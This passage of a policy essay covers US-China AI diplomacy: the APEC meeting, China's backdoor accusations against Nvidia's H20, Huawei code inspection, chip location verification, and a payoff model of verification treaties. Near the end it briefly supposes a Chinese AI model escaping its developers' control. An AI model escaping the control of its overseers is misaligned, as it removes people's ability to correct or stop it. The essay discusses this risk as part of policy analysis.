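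Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) doesn't mention inspection.

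Trump had been blunter that day in a speech to the other APEC leaders. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House pool reports, quotes him as saying the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* reports instead that he opposed "globalist" regulation. Either version would cover an inspection treaty, but the first would also rule out strict domestic rules, while the second is aimed at international ones.

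People outside government are already proposing subjects for the dialogue. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an op-ed in the Chinese business publication Caixin, Gilad Abiri suggests discussing what developers must do before they release a system. IFP, an American think tank, goes further and recommends that Washington use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China.

### China's questions about Nvidia's H20

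The closest real test of foreign-trusted equipment so far involved ordinary AI chips. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker version of the H100, to comply with American limits on chip exports to China. Washington blocked sales in April 2025 and said in mid-July that it would allow them again. On July 31, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry location tracking. It also claimed that American experts had called Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and disabling them remotely "mature".

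Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips had no kill switches either, and shouldn't have any, because hackers could find and use them. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, but Nvidia couldn't prove there wasn't one, because nobody can fully examine a chip that complex.

It is hard to know how much of this was about security, because Chinese officials also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. They discouraged purchases of the H20 and later of another Nvidia model. But the security fear wasn't absurd. That August, Reuters reported that American officials had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. An AI inspector would probably meet more suspicion than the H20 did, because its job would be to report to a rival, whereas the H20 was only meant to do calculations for its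 owner.

Britain was more patient with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. In 2010 Huawei opened a center in England, at its own expense, where engineers with British security clearances could read its code. In 2019, after nine years of this access, the center's oversight board said it could still give only limited assurance that the equipment was safe. One reason was that the engineers couldn't reliably confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. British officials blamed the flaws they found on poor engineering rather than the Chinese state. The government still ordered phone companies in 2020 to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, mainly because new American sanctions had made Huawei's future supply of chips uncertain.

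### Chips that report where they are

The tracking proposals that worried China's regulator included the Chip Security Act, which members of both houses of Congress introduced in May 2025. It would require exported advanced chips to have some means of confirming their location, and would require exporters to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had ended up somewhere other than its intended destination. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, sponsors will have to introduce it again.

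A server can check a chip's location by timing its answers. A signal in an optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a coded question and gets the answer 5 milliseconds later, the chip can't be more than 500 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay the answer but not speed it up, so he could cheat only by extracting the chip's secret key and answering from a computer near the server.

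In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software of this kind, which customers could choose to install. The check reveals roughly where a chip is but nothing about what it is computing, so it exposes far less of the host's information than an inspector that reads code. Chinese officials objected to it even when it was only a proposal. The bill would let Washington locate chips in China and give Beijing nothing in return, and Chinese officials would have had better reason to accept a mutual arrangement.

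### Does the leader have less reason to agree?

The country that is ahead in AI may have less reason to accept a treaty with inspectors than the country that is behind. Suppose the United States and China are racing for a prize worth 100 points, and the United States has a 60 percent chance of winning and China a 40 percent chance, unless the race ends in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If the probability of disaster is d, racing is worth 60 × (1 − d) points to the United States and 40 × (1 − d) to China.

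All the numbers here and in the table are invented. A treaty on equal terms would remove the danger and give each country 50 points, minus 5 for the secrets that inspectors expose. China would gain from it even if racing were perfectly safe, since 45 is more than 40. The United States would gain only if the danger, d, were above 25 percent, because 60 × (1 − d) would then be less than 45. The table repeats this calculation for larger leads and for an inspector that exposes no secrets.

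| Leader's chance of winning the race | Danger needed if inspectors cost 5 points | Danger needed if inspectors expose nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 17% |
| 70% | 36% | 29% |
| 80% | 44% | 38% |
| 90% | 50% | 44% |

In this example, the size of the lead matters more than the quality of the inspector. A perfect inspector lowers the level of danger needed to justify signing by only six to eight points, while increasing the leader's chance of winning from 60 to 90 percent raises that level by 25 points or more. If American officials think they are far ahead, better engineering alone probably won't persuade them to sign.

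The two governments' behavior partly fits this. According to ChinaTechNews, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, while Xi and Wang have called for common rules. But China also rejected a slowdown, which a country that is behind should welcome if the terms are equal. And in the test-ban talks, the Soviet Union refused inspectors even though it was the weaker side.

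Negotiators could offer the leader better terms, such as a higher limit on training runs. If the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100 points, and racing carries a 20 percent risk of a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing, then racing is worth 64 points to the leader and 16 to the follower. If a treaty split the prize 70 to 30 and inspections reduced each share by 5 points, the leader would get 65 and the follower 25. Both would gain, but the follower would have to agree to stay behind.

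### Would trade pressure work?

Goldstein and Salib argue that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that Washington must be ready to threaten to throttle China in order to get a mutual deal. The most obvious way to throttle China would be to further restrict its access to advanced chips.

In the example above, suppose such restrictions would raise the American chance of winning from 60 to 80 percent. Racing would then be worth half as much to China, so it would accept much worse terms. But racing would also be worth more to the United States, which would prefer an equal treaty only if the danger were above 44 percent, instead of 25. The restrictions could therefore make China more willing to sign and the United States less willing. The plan works best if American leaders already want the treaty and would rather not carry out the threat.

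Other countries have admitted inspectors under pressure. Iraq readmitted them in 2002 under threat of invasion, and Iran accepted closer inspection in 2015 in exchange for relief from sanctions. Both were much weaker than the countries pressing them, whereas China can retaliate. In October 2025 it announced broad new controls on exports of rare earths, metals that American industry needs. Within weeks, Washington and Beijing had each agreed to suspend their newest export restrictions for a year.

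The H20 dispute raises another doubt, because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying chips that Washington had decided to sell. But Chinese companies still want American computing power, and many rent it abroad. Days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States moved to limit these rentals too, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Such restrictions give Beijing a reason to admit inspectors only if Washington offers to withhold or lift them in return.

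### Would a shared danger create the will?

Singer, one of the two Carnegie analysts, thinks China's position may well change once its own companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their models (Leicht and Singer). In the example, this would raise d, the only change that makes a treaty more attractive to both countries.

The Hugging Face attack gives this view some support. It helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, but it had much less effect on the two governments. Four months later Trump still opposed regulation, and Beijing may have seen the attack as one American company's mistake.

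Nuclear history suggests that a frightening event produces warning systems more easily than inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a test ban without inspectors that August. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing until Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months. The Convention on Nuclear Safety took until 1994. Under it, governments report on their own reactors and question one another's reports, but they don't have to admit inspectors.

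The incident channel of September 2026 follows this pattern. A worse accident might lead to more cooperation, but it could also lead a government to refuse outside access. If a Chinese model escaped its developers' control, Beijing might fear that inspectors would discover how weak its safeguards were, or copy the model. Testing an AI inspector beforehand would help, because leaders who are briefly willing to sign an agreement would probably choose from what is ready.

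### Does Beijing see pacing as containment?

Singer attributes the "fearmongering" remark partly to fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain China's economic development. American writing about pacing gives Chinese officials grounds to suspect such an attempt. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and shouldn't make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China could plausibly refuse any agreement that helped the United States gain that advantage.

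In November the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. When asked about it, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to drawing ideological lines in AI and forming closed, exclusive groups (Zeng (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). Chip exports were still in dispute after the Shenzhen summit (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

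Amodei would presumably reply that export controls buy time for safety and that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Even if he is right, under his plan China would have to accept checks on its compliance while the United States kept restricting its access to chips. Beijing may also be using talk of containment as an excuse because it expects to catch up soon and doesn't want any limits. Washington could test this by offering equal limits, mutual inspection and some relief on chips. If Beijing still refused, containment would look like a pretext. Washington has shown no interest in making such an offer.

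### American voters and Congress

Americans are more cautious about AI than their president. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Most also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. A treaty with China could appeal to Americans' desire for safety but conflict with their desire to lead in AI. Support for safety rules also doesn't imply support for an inspector that Beijing trusts.

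Public support may not be enough to get a treaty approved. In a June 1999 poll, 82 percent of Americans favored approving the nuclear test ban treaty, but the Senate rejected it four months later.

Domestic bills may matter more than polls, because a government can't promise a rival access to records it has no power to obtain itself. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to a Department of Energy testing program, and would fine them at least $1 million a day for releasing such a model without taking part. The program would have no role for foreign inspectors.

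In his November essay, Amodei outlined a broader law with audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Leicht doubts that Congress will act in time. Such a law would give officials the power to demand training records, and American companies would get used to providing those records. Congress would still have to decide whether a program that Beijing trusts could read them.
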